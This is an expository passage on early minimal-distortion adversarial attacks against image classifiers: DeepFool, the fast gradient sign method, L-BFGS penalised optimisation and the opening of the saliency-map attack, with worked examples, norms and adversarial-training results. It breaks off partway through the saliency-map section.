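# DeepFool, the saliency-map attack and universal adversarial perturbations: early minimal-distortion attacks and their use on audio

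## What problem do minimal-distortion attacks solve?

DeepFool, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack and universal adversarial perturbations are three methods for creating adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that make a model's output wrong. All three target image classifiers and aim to change the image as little as possible. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) described the first method in November 2015, and *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) described the saliency-map attack the same month. Universal perturbations followed in 2016, with Moosavi-Dezfooli again as first author.

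*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces attacks on trained classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and later Lowd and Meek, altered the text of e-mails to get past spam filters. Those attackers could rewrite the whole message, but deep neural networks could be fooled by surprisingly small changes. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports that the human eye could not tell altered pictures from the originals on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

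### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel intensities, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 intensities. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie.

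Take an image of only four pixels, $x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4)$, and a classifier with two classes, cat and dog. Suppose that the cat logit minus the dog logit is

$$g(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - 4x_3 + 2x_4 + 2.$$

Here $g(x) = 0.9$, so the label is cat, and the boundary is the set of images where $g = 0$. The gradient of $g$ with respect to the input, $(2, 1, -4, 2)$, gives how fast $g$ changes with each pixel. Brightening the third pixel by 0.01 lowers $g$ by 0.04, more than an equal change to any other pixel could.

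A real network's function is nonlinear, so the gradient differs from image to image, but backpropagation still computes it quickly. An attacker uses the same procedure that training uses to adjust the network's weights, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

### How large is a change?

Two different perturbations $r$ bring the four-pixel image exactly to the boundary, where any further step in the same direction changes the classifier's label from cat to dog. One changes every pixel by 0.1, and the other changes only the third pixel, by 0.225. Which is smaller depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of changes into a single size.

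| Norm | What it measures | $r = (-0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$ | $r = (0, 0, 0.225, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of changed entries | 4 | 1 |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.4 | 0.225 |
| l2 | Euclidean length | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| l-infinity | largest change to any entry | 0.1 | 0.225 |

The l1 and l2 norms are given by $\|r\|_p = (\sum_i |r_i|^p)^{1/p}$ with $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, and the l-infinity norm is the limit as $p$ grows. The single-pixel change is smaller than the spread-out one under l0 and l1, but larger under l2 and l-infinity. Minimising l0 therefore tends to leave a few conspicuous specks, while minimising l-infinity lays a faint texture over the whole picture. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no norm matches human perception perfectly and decline to say which is best. Researchers use these norms because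 they are easy to compute and roughly track what people notice.

### How far, and how often

With a norm chosen, an attacker can pose the task in two ways. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x+r) \neq \text{label}(x), \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

A fixed-budget attack takes a maximum size $\epsilon$ as given and does as much damage as it can within it. Damage here means the loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label $y$:

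$$\max_r L(x+r, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_p \leq \epsilon, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

Solving the minimum-norm problem gives the distance from an image to the boundary. For the four-pixel image, that distance is 0.1 in the l-infinity norm. Solving the fixed-budget problem over many images shows how often a given budget is enough. On this image, a budget of 0.05 fails because it can only lower $g$ to 0.45, while a budget of 0.15 succeeds.

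Distances carry more information than success rates. Serban and colleagues give two definitions from Bastani and colleagues that relate the two exactly. A classifier's point-wise robustness at an image is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and its adversarial frequency at $\epsilon$ is the share of images whose distance is at most $\epsilon$. The distances therefore give the frequency for every budget, while a fixed-budget run gives it for only one. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) also claims this advantage for minimal-distortion attacks.

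*AttackBench* (2024) gives two reasons why the minimum-norm problem is harder to solve. The constraint has no useful gradient, because a label either changes or it does not, and the attack must both find a perturbation that works and shrink it. For a deep network the problem has no closed-form solution, so each attack returns only an upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) states formally. A weak attack overestimates that distance and makes a fragile classifier look more robust than it is.

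The reason to look for the smallest perturbation is less obvious than the early papers suggest. Serban and colleagues argue that a machine cannot tell a large perturbation from a small one, and that in many settings no human is watching, so a real attacker often has no reason to be subtle. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or remove it. Serban and colleagues conclude that minimal perturbations matter mainly for robustness, meaning how well a model holds up under small deviations from what it expects. That seems right, and it fits the stated aim of DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at a given image as the size of the minimal perturbation, and they want to measure it accurately.

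### What the attacker knows and wants

All the methods in this section assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients from them. Papernot and colleagues note that their attack does not require total knowledge, because it does not need the training data. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

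Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one, such as "ostrich" for a picture of a dog. Carlini and Wagner note that running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input solves the untargeted problem. It follows that the minimum untargeted distance is never larger than the minimum distance for any particular target. With only two classes, the two problems are the same.

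A perturbation computed on one model often succeeds on another, so an attacker without white-box access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting perturbation on the target. Szegedy and colleagues observed this transfer between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on different portions of the data.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, suggested that adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. They tested this by generating adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to a much simpler linear classifier, a softmax model with no hidden layers. On the examples that fooled the deep network, the simple model gave the same wrong answer 54.6% of the time. When both models erred, they agreed on the wrong class in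 84.6% of cases. They said their hypothesis does not explain all the errors that transfer, which is consistent with these figures. Transfer is common, but an attacker cannot rely on it for any particular image.

### Two methods before November 2015

Szegedy and colleagues went straight at the minimum-norm problem, in its targeted form and with the l2 norm. Since the requirement "the label must be $t$" is awkward for an optimiser, they replaced it with a penalty and minimised

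$$c\,\|r\|_2 + L(x+r, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

(Carlini and Wagner write the same objective with the squared length.) The loss term now measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label $t$, so minimising it moves the image towards that label, while the other term keeps the image close to the original. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. If $c$ is too large, the image hardly changes and keeps its old label. If $c$ is too small, the image gets the label $t$ but changes more than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for one value of $c$, checks the label, adjusts $c$ and solves again, searching for the value that gives the image closest to the original with the label $t$.

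The solver is box-constrained L-BFGS, and the attack is often known by that name. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients, and the box constraint keeps every pixel within its legal range. Because a deep network's loss is not convex, the solver can settle in a local minimum, so the perturbation it finds is an approximation to the smallest one.

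The optimisation is also slow. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that a network benefits somewhat from training on adversarial examples, but such training constantly needs new examples, and running a long optimisation for each image made it impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues derived a faster method from an argument about why adversarial perturbations exist.

Their argument starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If no entry of the input may move by more than $\epsilon$, the most damaging change moves every entry by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. The output then shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of entries and $m$ is the average size of a weight, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. In the four-pixel example $m$ is 2.25, so the shift is $9\epsilon$,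 and $\epsilon = 0.1$ just cancels the margin of 0.9. With 784 pixels, the same average weight and the same margin, an $\epsilon$ of about 0.0005 would be enough, which is roughly an eighth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Trained weights are usually smaller when there are more inputs, so the example exaggerates how much the required $\epsilon$ falls, but it does fall.

Goodfellow and colleagues then supposed that deep networks, which their designers build from nearly linear parts so that they are easy to train, behave much the same way close to any given image. That gives the fast gradient sign method:

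$$r = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right).$$

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and takes one step, moving every pixel with a nonzero derivative by $\epsilon$. For the four-pixel image with $\epsilon = 0.1$, it produces the spread-out perturbation in the table. The step is the worst perturbation within the budget for a linear two-class model like the one in this example, but only approximates the worst one for a deep network.

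The fast gradient sign method was good at producing errors. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a maxout network (a type of network with piecewise-linear units) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images. On GoogLeNet, a much larger network for ImageNet photographs, a step of 0.007 changed the predicted label of one image from panda to gibbon. The method was also fast enough to make adversarial training practical, which reduced a maxout network's error rate on such altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

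None of these figures measures an image's distance from the nearest decision boundary, though. A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read digits altered that much, since MNIST images are nearly pure black and white, but the 89.4% figure doesn't show how many digits would have been misclassified with a budget of 0.05. Carlini and Wagner stress that the method was designed for speed and shouldn't be expected to produce minimal perturbations. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that tuning $\epsilon$ for each image doesn't solve the problem, because the search still runs along a single direction and the nearest boundary may lie in another.

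Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and distortion, defining distortion as the l2 length of the perturbation divided by that of the image. On a CIFAR-10 network, the penalised optimisation averaged a distortion of 0.024 but took more than 50 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop, so the 10,000 test images would take almost six days. The fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds per image but averaged 0.12, five times as much distortion. They list no result from the penalised optimisation for the two ImageNet networks.

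The DeepFool paper's comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method. It fixed $\epsilon$ at the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so easily fooled images received more change than they needed. It also measured the l2 length of the perturbations, although the fast gradient sign method controls their l-infinity norm. Even so, the paper found data sets on which no $\epsilon$, however large, fooled the network on every image, and a method that sometimes finds no adversarial example is a poor way to measure how much change is needed to fool a network.

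By late 2015, a researcher could estimate the distance to the nearest decision boundary accurately for a few images or roughly for many. Neither method limited how many pixels it changed, and both had to start afresh on every new image. DeepFool addressed the trade-off between accuracy and speed with an untargeted search that estimates this distance in a few gradient steps. The saliency-map attack let an attacker reach a chosen wrong label by changing only a small share of the pixels. Universal perturbations removed the need for a separate computation for each image. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes such a perturbation as one fixed pattern, computed from a small part of the data, that changes the label of most images to which it is added.

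## How does DeepFool find a nearly smallest perturbation?

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the point on the decision boundary nearest to an image. Deep networks are not linear, so DeepFool approximates the network with a linear function around the current image, uses the formula to move the image, and repeats both steps until the predicted label changes.

### A linear classifier with two classes

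Let $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, with the sign of $f$ giving the label. The boundary, where $f = 0$, is a hyperplane (the many-dimensional counterpart of a flat plane), and the weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to it. Adding a perturbation $r$ changes $f$ by $w^\top r$, so $r$ reaches the boundary only if $w^\top r = -f(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w^\top r|$ is never more than $\|w\|_2 \|r\|_2$. It follows that no perturbation shorter than $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$ can reach the boundary. A perturbation of exactly that length does reach it if it runs parallel to $w$:

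$$r_* = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

This moves the image to its orthogonal projection on the boundary. In the four-pixel example, $g(x)$ is 0.9 and the gradient $(2, 1, -4, 2)$ has length 5, so the l2 distance to the boundary is 0.9/5 = 0.18. The minimal perturbation is $(-0.072, -0.036, 0.144, -0.072)$. It is shorter than the spread-out and single-pixel changes in the table of norms, which had l2 lengths of 0.2 and 0.225. Each pixel changes in proportion to its weight, so the third pixel changes most.

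### A curved boundary

For a nonlinear $f$, the boundary bends and the formula no longer gives the exact answer. DeepFool replaces $f$ near the current image $x_i$ with its tangent, $f(x_i) + \nabla f(x_i)^\top r$, and projects the image onto the hyperplane where the tangent is zero:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{f(x_i)}{\|v_i\|_2^2}\, v_i, \qquad \text{where } v_i = \nabla f(x_i).$$

It then computes a new gradient at $x_{i+1}$ and repeats the step, stopping when $f$ changes sign. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

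With a single input variable, this is Newton's method for finding the root of an equation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify the version with many inputs as the normal flow method, a form of Newton's method for systems with more unknowns than equations. They also describe it as gradient descent with an automatically chosen step size, so an attacker doesn't have to tune one. A few steps are enough if the function is close to linear.

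Newton's method also shows why DeepFool needs a small correction at the end. For $f(x) = x^2 - 2$, the boundary is at $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.414. From $x = 3$, where $f$ is positive, the steps lead to 1.833, then 1.462, then 1.415. Later steps get closer but never cross the root, so in exact arithmetic the label would never change. This happens because the curve bends upwards, so each tangent lies below it and reaches zero before the curve does.

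Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by $1 + \eta$, with $\eta = 0.02$ in their experiments. After three steps, the total change in the example is −1.585, and enlarging it by 2% moves $x$ past the root to 1.383. After only two steps, the same enlargement would leave $x$ at 1.431, just short of the root, so the correction works only once the iterates are close to the boundary.

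Curvature can also make DeepFool overshoot the boundary. From $x = 1$, where $f$ is −1 and its slope is 2, the first step goes to 1.5. The sign of $f$ has changed, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation of 0.5, although 0.414 would have reached the root. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, found signs of this error in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They gradually shrank DeepFool's perturbations and counted how many still fooled the network. The count dropped sharply only at about 0.9 of the original length, whereas it would have dropped as soon as the shrinking began if the perturbations had ended on the boundary.

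With more than one input, DeepFool can also end at a boundary point that isn't the nearest one to the start. Let $f(a, b) = a^2 + 4b^2 - 4$, whose boundary is an ellipse, and start from $(4, 2)$. DeepFool moves to $(3.3, 0.6)$, then to about $(2.47, 0)$ and $(2.05, 0)$, and settles at $(2, 0)$. That point is 2.83 from the start, while the nearest point on the ellipse, about $(1.87, 0.36)$, is 2.69 away. Each step is the shortest one from the current point to the boundary given by the tangent there, but DeepFool never checks whether the total perturbation is still the shortest from the original image.

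Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the algorithm greedy and said it is not guaranteed to converge to the minimal perturbation, though they believed its results to be good approximations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later proved that, for two classes, the steps converge to a point on the boundary if the gradient changes slowly enough and never becomes too small, and if the boundary is close enough to the starting image. They did not prove that this point is the nearest one on the boundary.

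The formula also doesn't keep pixel intensities between 0 and 1. An implementation can clip the finished image to that range, but clipping may undo part of the last step.

### More than two classes

With several classes, the image has a separate boundary with each rival of its current label $k_0$, at the points where the two logits tie. In a linear classifier each of these boundaries is a hyperplane, and together they enclose the region of images labelled $k_0$, a convex polyhedron. The shortest way out is through the nearest face. DeepFool therefore works out the distance to every rival's hyperplane and picks the smallest:

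$$\hat{l} = \arg\min_{k \neq k_0} \frac{|f_k(x) - f_{k_0}(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_{k_0}(x)\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a change to the image can close it. Suppose that an image with two pixels is at $x = (0, 0)$ and has label 1, and that a change of $(a, b)$ gives

$$f_2 - f_1 = -2 + 2a, \qquad f_3 - f_1 = -1.3 + 0.6a + 0.8b.$$

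The example starts from the origin to keep the arithmetic simple, although a real image could not have negative intensities. Class 2 is nearer than class 3, even though class 3 has the second-highest logit. Class 2 trails the top logit by 2, and class 3 trails it by 1.3. The gradient difference for class 2 is $(2, 0)$, with length 2, and the one for class 3 is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with length 1. Dividing each logit gap by the corresponding length gives a distance of 2/2 = 1 for class 2 and 1.3/1 = 1.3 for class 3, so an attacker who aimed at the runner-up would need a larger perturbation. The minimal perturbation is $(1, 0)$.

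For a deep network, DeepFool linearises every logit at the current image, moves to the nearest of the resulting hyperplanes, and repeats the process from the new image. The class with the nearest hyperplane can change between steps. DeepFool stops as soon as the network assigns any label other than the original.

DeepFool is therefore an untargeted attack, as Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) note in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which describes their open-source implementation. A targeted version differs only slightly. It keeps the chosen class as the rival throughout and continues until the classifier predicts that class. In the example above, reaching class 3 would require moving the image by 1.3 instead of 1. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues modified their own variant of DeepFool in this way and tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The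 targeted perturbations had a median l2 length of 0.22, twice that of the untargeted ones, and the attack failed to reach the target on 1.8% of the images.

Comparing all the rival classes takes extra computation. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) note in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that DeepFool needs the full Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input entry. The computation grows with the number of pixels times the number of classes, which they say researchers have largely overlooked. The fast gradient sign method needs the gradient of only one number, the loss. ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 classes, so the difference can be large. The CleverHans implementation lets the user limit how many classes DeepFool compares, but this may leave out the nearest one. It also has a maximum number of iterations and a rule against vanishing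 updates, which the square-root example shows to be necessary.

### Other norms

The same derivation works for other lp norms if Hölder's inequality, $|w^\top r| \leq \|w\|_q \|r\|_p$ with $q = p/(p-1)$, replaces Cauchy–Schwarz. The smallest lp perturbation that reaches the hyperplane therefore has size $|f(x)| / \|w\|_q$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the lp norm.

For several classes, let $f'_k$ be the logit gap between class $k$ and the current label, and $w'_k$ the difference between their gradients. DeepFool then picks the rival with the smallest $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_q$ and takes the step

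$$r = \frac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\|w'_{\hat{l}}\|_q^q}\, |w'_{\hat{l}}|^{q-1} \odot \text{sign}(w'_{\hat{l}}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With $p = 2$, $q$ is also 2 and the step is the projection from before. For the l-infinity norm $q$ is 1, and the step simplifies to

$$r = \frac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\|w'_{\hat{l}}\|_1}\, \text{sign}(w'_{\hat{l}}).$$

Every pixel with a nonzero derivative now moves by the same amount, as in the fast gradient sign method. For a linear classifier with two classes, the two methods move the image in the same direction. DeepFool calculates how far to move it, whereas the user of the fast gradient sign method has to choose the distance $\epsilon$.

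The nearest class can depend on the norm used to measure the perturbation. In the example with three classes, the l1 norms of the gradient differences are 2 for class 2 and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for class 3. The l-infinity distances are therefore 2/2 = 1 and 1.3/1.4 = 0.929, so class 3 is now the nearest, with the perturbation $(0.929, 0.929)$. This is because changing either pixel helps to close the gap for class 3, and changing the second pixel as much as the first does not increase the l-infinity norm.

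### What the 2015 experiments found

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks. For MNIST, they trained a fully connected network and a LeNet, a small convolutional network. For CIFAR-10, they trained a larger LeNet and a Network in Network (NIN), a deeper convolutional design. For ImageNet, they used two pretrained networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet.

The table gives the average l2 length of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's l2 length, with the time per image in brackets. The times for the ImageNet networks were measured on a graphics card and the others on a laptop.

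| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Penalised optimisation (L-BFGS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 (0.05 s) | 0.39 (0.01 s) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
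| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | – |

DeepFool found the shortest perturbations on every network. They were between 4% and 23% shorter than those found by penalised optimisation, and DeepFool was at least 30 times faster, usually needing fewer than three iterations. Every attack gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation's length, so DeepFool's shorter perturbations show that the slower optimiser had not been reaching the minimum.

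DeepFool took roughly four to ten times as long as the fast gradient sign method and produced perturbations 3.5 to 25 times smaller. The largest gap was on GoogLeNet, where the perturbation size was 0.0019 for DeepFool and 0.047 for the fast gradient sign method. Part of the gap arises because the fast gradient sign method used a single $\epsilon$ for every image, although that $\epsilon$ had to fool the network on only 90% of the images, so the hardest 10% did not increase it.

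Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool the ImageNet networks. The averages in the table are larger, about 1/370 of the image's length for CaffeNet and 1/530 for GoogLeNet. Changes of this size are still hard to see.

The table also shows that a more accurate network is not always more robust. On CIFAR-10, NIN made half as many test errors as LeNet but had a smaller average distance to its boundary. GoogLeNet was more accurate than CaffeNet but easier to fool. On MNIST, the more accurate network was also more robust. Six networks are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are enough to show that test error is not a substitute for measuring distance.

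A second comparison used the l-infinity norm, which suits the fast gradient sign method better. DeepFool used its l-infinity step. The figures are the largest change to any entry, divided by the image's largest entry.

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
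| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

The fast gradient sign method again used an $\epsilon$ that fooled the network on 90% of the images. DeepFool's changes were still smaller, but only by a factor of two to three, compared with about 3.5 to 5 under the l2 norm on the same networks. Some of the gap in the first table therefore comes from the choice of norm.

Neither comparison shows how close DeepFool came to the true minimum, because the other two attacks had no guarantee of finding it either. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues applied a test that needs no rival attack. A minimal l2 perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise a shorter route would exist slightly to one side. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient where it ends should therefore be close to 1. (In the ellipse example the angle is 45 degrees and the cosine 0.71.)

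On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's average cosine was 0.89 for a LeNet but only 0.14 for a much deeper ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a similarly deeper Wide ResNet. These cosines use the gradient at the perturbed image, which may lie some way past the boundary, so overshooting could explain part of the drop. Even so, DeepFool's approximation seems to have been good on the small networks in the original tests and considerably worse on the deeper networks that followed, where later attacks find smaller perturbations.

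### Training on DeepFool's images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used adversarial images to make networks more robust. They trained three copies of each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training data). One copy trained only on DeepFool's images, another only on images from the fast gradient sign method, and the third on the original data. For the first two, they halved the usual learning rate and computed the perturbed images once, reusing them in every epoch.

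Training on DeepFool's images increased the average distance to the boundary, as measured by DeepFool, by 50% for the MNIST networks and about 40% for NIN. Much of the gain came after a single epoch. Images from the fast gradient sign method sometimes made a network less robust than before. The two kinds of images also had opposite effects on the error rate for ordinary test images:

| Network | After original images | After DeepFool images | After fast gradient sign images |
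|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient sign images did harm because their perturbations were too large. To check this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3 and repeated the training. The larger the perturbations, the less robust the trained network became. One of their pictures suggests why. DeepFool makes the network classify a handwritten 1 as a 7, but as the perturbation grows, the digit starts to look like a 7 to a person too, so training on it with the label 1 teaches the network something false.

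Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) later gave a mathematical reason to expect the same result in *MMA Training*. They call the distance from an image to the boundary its margin, and prove that lowering the network's loss at the shortest successful perturbation, with a suitable step size, increases the margin. Training with a longer perturbation raises only an upper bound on the margin, so the margin itself may not increase. Perturbations two or three times as long as DeepFool's would usually be longer than the margin. Training with a perturbation shorter than the margin is safer because it raises a lower bound.

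However, the theorem applies to the shortest perturbation for the current network. The 2015 experiment kept using perturbations computed for the original network, so they were out of date as soon as the weights changed. This may explain why most of the benefit came early.

The fast gradient sign images may have given poor results for a reason other than the size of their perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that adversarial training lowered the error of their MNIST network from 0.94% to 0.84%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and attribute it to the earlier work's modified cost function, which combined the loss on original images with the loss on perturbed ones. The networks in the DeepFool experiment saw no original images during the extra epochs, so the experiment shows only that large perturbations are harmful when networks are trained on perturbed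 images alone.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained NIN for extra epochs on fast gradient sign images, at a tenth of the usual learning rate, and measured its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. Measured with DeepFool, the network became less robust after the first extra epoch. The fast gradient sign measurements did not show this drop, and they overstated the later improvement.

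In *Deep Defense*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018) checked the robustness gains by repeating the DeepFool training on similar networks and testing the trained networks with other attacks as well. One was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and brings the image back within a fixed budget after each one. The budget was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, in the l-infinity norm.

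| Network | Relative distance before | After | Accuracy under PGD before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.111 | 0.162 | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.205 | 0.263 | 26.2% | 50.7% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 21.3% | 27.1% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.042 | 0.053 | 34.4% | 45.5% |

The distances did increase, though mostly by less than in the original report. The increase also appeared under the attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016, where the average l2 perturbation needed to fool the fully connected network rose from 0.84 to 1.17. But a longer average distance did not always give much protection. The fully connected network had the largest relative gain of the four, almost 50%, yet PGD still fooled it on about 96% of the digits because its boundary, though farther away, was still within the perturbation budget for most images.

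Yan and colleagues also saw robustness fall during the later epochs of this training while accuracy kept rising, as in the original experiment. Their method made the length of DeepFool's perturbation part of the training objective, so the perturbation changed along with the weights. For the fully connected network, this raised the relative distance to 0.225 and the accuracy under PGD to 33.2%. The comparison suggests that outdated perturbations had made the original method less effective, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

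Images made by PGD, rather than by DeepFool or the fast gradient sign method, became the preferred material for adversarial training. According to *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), this happened because networks trained with the fast gradient sign method proved too weak against PGD. The paper writes training on PGD's images as a min-max problem: for each image, find the perturbation within the budget that gives the largest loss, then adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

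Training on near-minimal perturbations has had some success since then. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, then for 60 more on images perturbed by their improved version of DeepFool. They compared it with a public model trained on images from DDN, another minimum-norm attack. When they attacked both models with the improved DeepFool, the median l2 size of the perturbation required to fool the model was 1.01 for their model and 0.73 for the DDN-trained one. Their model was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 90.8% against 89.0%. The advantage was much smaller under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks used to measure accuracy under perturbations up to a fixed size. With perturbations limited to an l2 size of 0.5, their model classified 68.1% of the images correctly and the DDN-trained model 67.5%.

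## How does the saliency-map attack decide which pixels to change?

DeepFool usually changes almost every pixel of an image by a small amount. The saliency-map attack instead keeps the l0 norm, the number of changed pixels, small. It pushes a few pixels fully to white or black until the network outputs the attacker's chosen label. Papernot and colleagues expected this approach to help attackers with inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter than images.

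### The forward derivative

The attack starts from what Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative, which is the Jacobian of the function $F$ that the network has learned:

$$\nabla F(x) = \left[\frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Each entry in the matrix gives the rate at which the output for class $j$ changes as pixel $i$ gets brighter. For an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels and ten classes, the matrix has 7,840 entries. Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative because they compute it by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the input towards the output.

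Earlier attacks used the gradient of the training loss, which has only one number per pixel. Sheatsley and colleagues write out how the two are related:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial F} \cdot \nabla F(x).$$

The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the derivatives in the Jacobian, with weights that depend on the loss. An attacker cannot tell from this sum whether brightening a pixel raises the target class's score, lowers the current class's score or mostly affects a third class. The Jacobian has a separate derivative for each class and pixel, so the attacker can choose how to combine them.

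Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, rounding inputs and outputs to 0 or 1. With the first input at 1, the network's output is 0.11 when the second input is 0.37, and 0.95 when it is 0.43. Both 0.37 and 0.43 round to 0, so the correct answer is 0 each time, but the output of 0.95 rounds to 1. The forward derivative has a sharp peak around this jump and is small wherever either input is close to 0, so the attacker can use it to find where a small change is likely to work.

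### Scoring a pixel

Suppose that the attacker wants the label $t$. Brightening pixel $i$ helps if it raises the output for $t$ and lowers the outputs for the other classes. Two numbers from the Jacobian describe these effects:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial F_t(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The saliency score for brightening the pixel is the product

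$$S_i = \alpha_i\,|\beta_i|,$$

provided that $\alpha_i \geq 0$ and $\beta_i \leq 0$. If either condition fails, the score is 0. The conditions rule out any pixel that would lower the target or raise the other classes in total. Among the remaining pixels, a high score means that brightening the pixel raises the target strongly, lowers the others strongly, or both. The scores of all the pixels together form the adversarial saliency map. Researchers had already used saliency maps to visualise which parts of an image influence a classifier.

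For darkening a pixel, the signs are reversed. The score is 0 if $\alpha_i > 0$ or $\beta_i < 0$, and $|\alpha_i|\,\beta_i$ otherwise.

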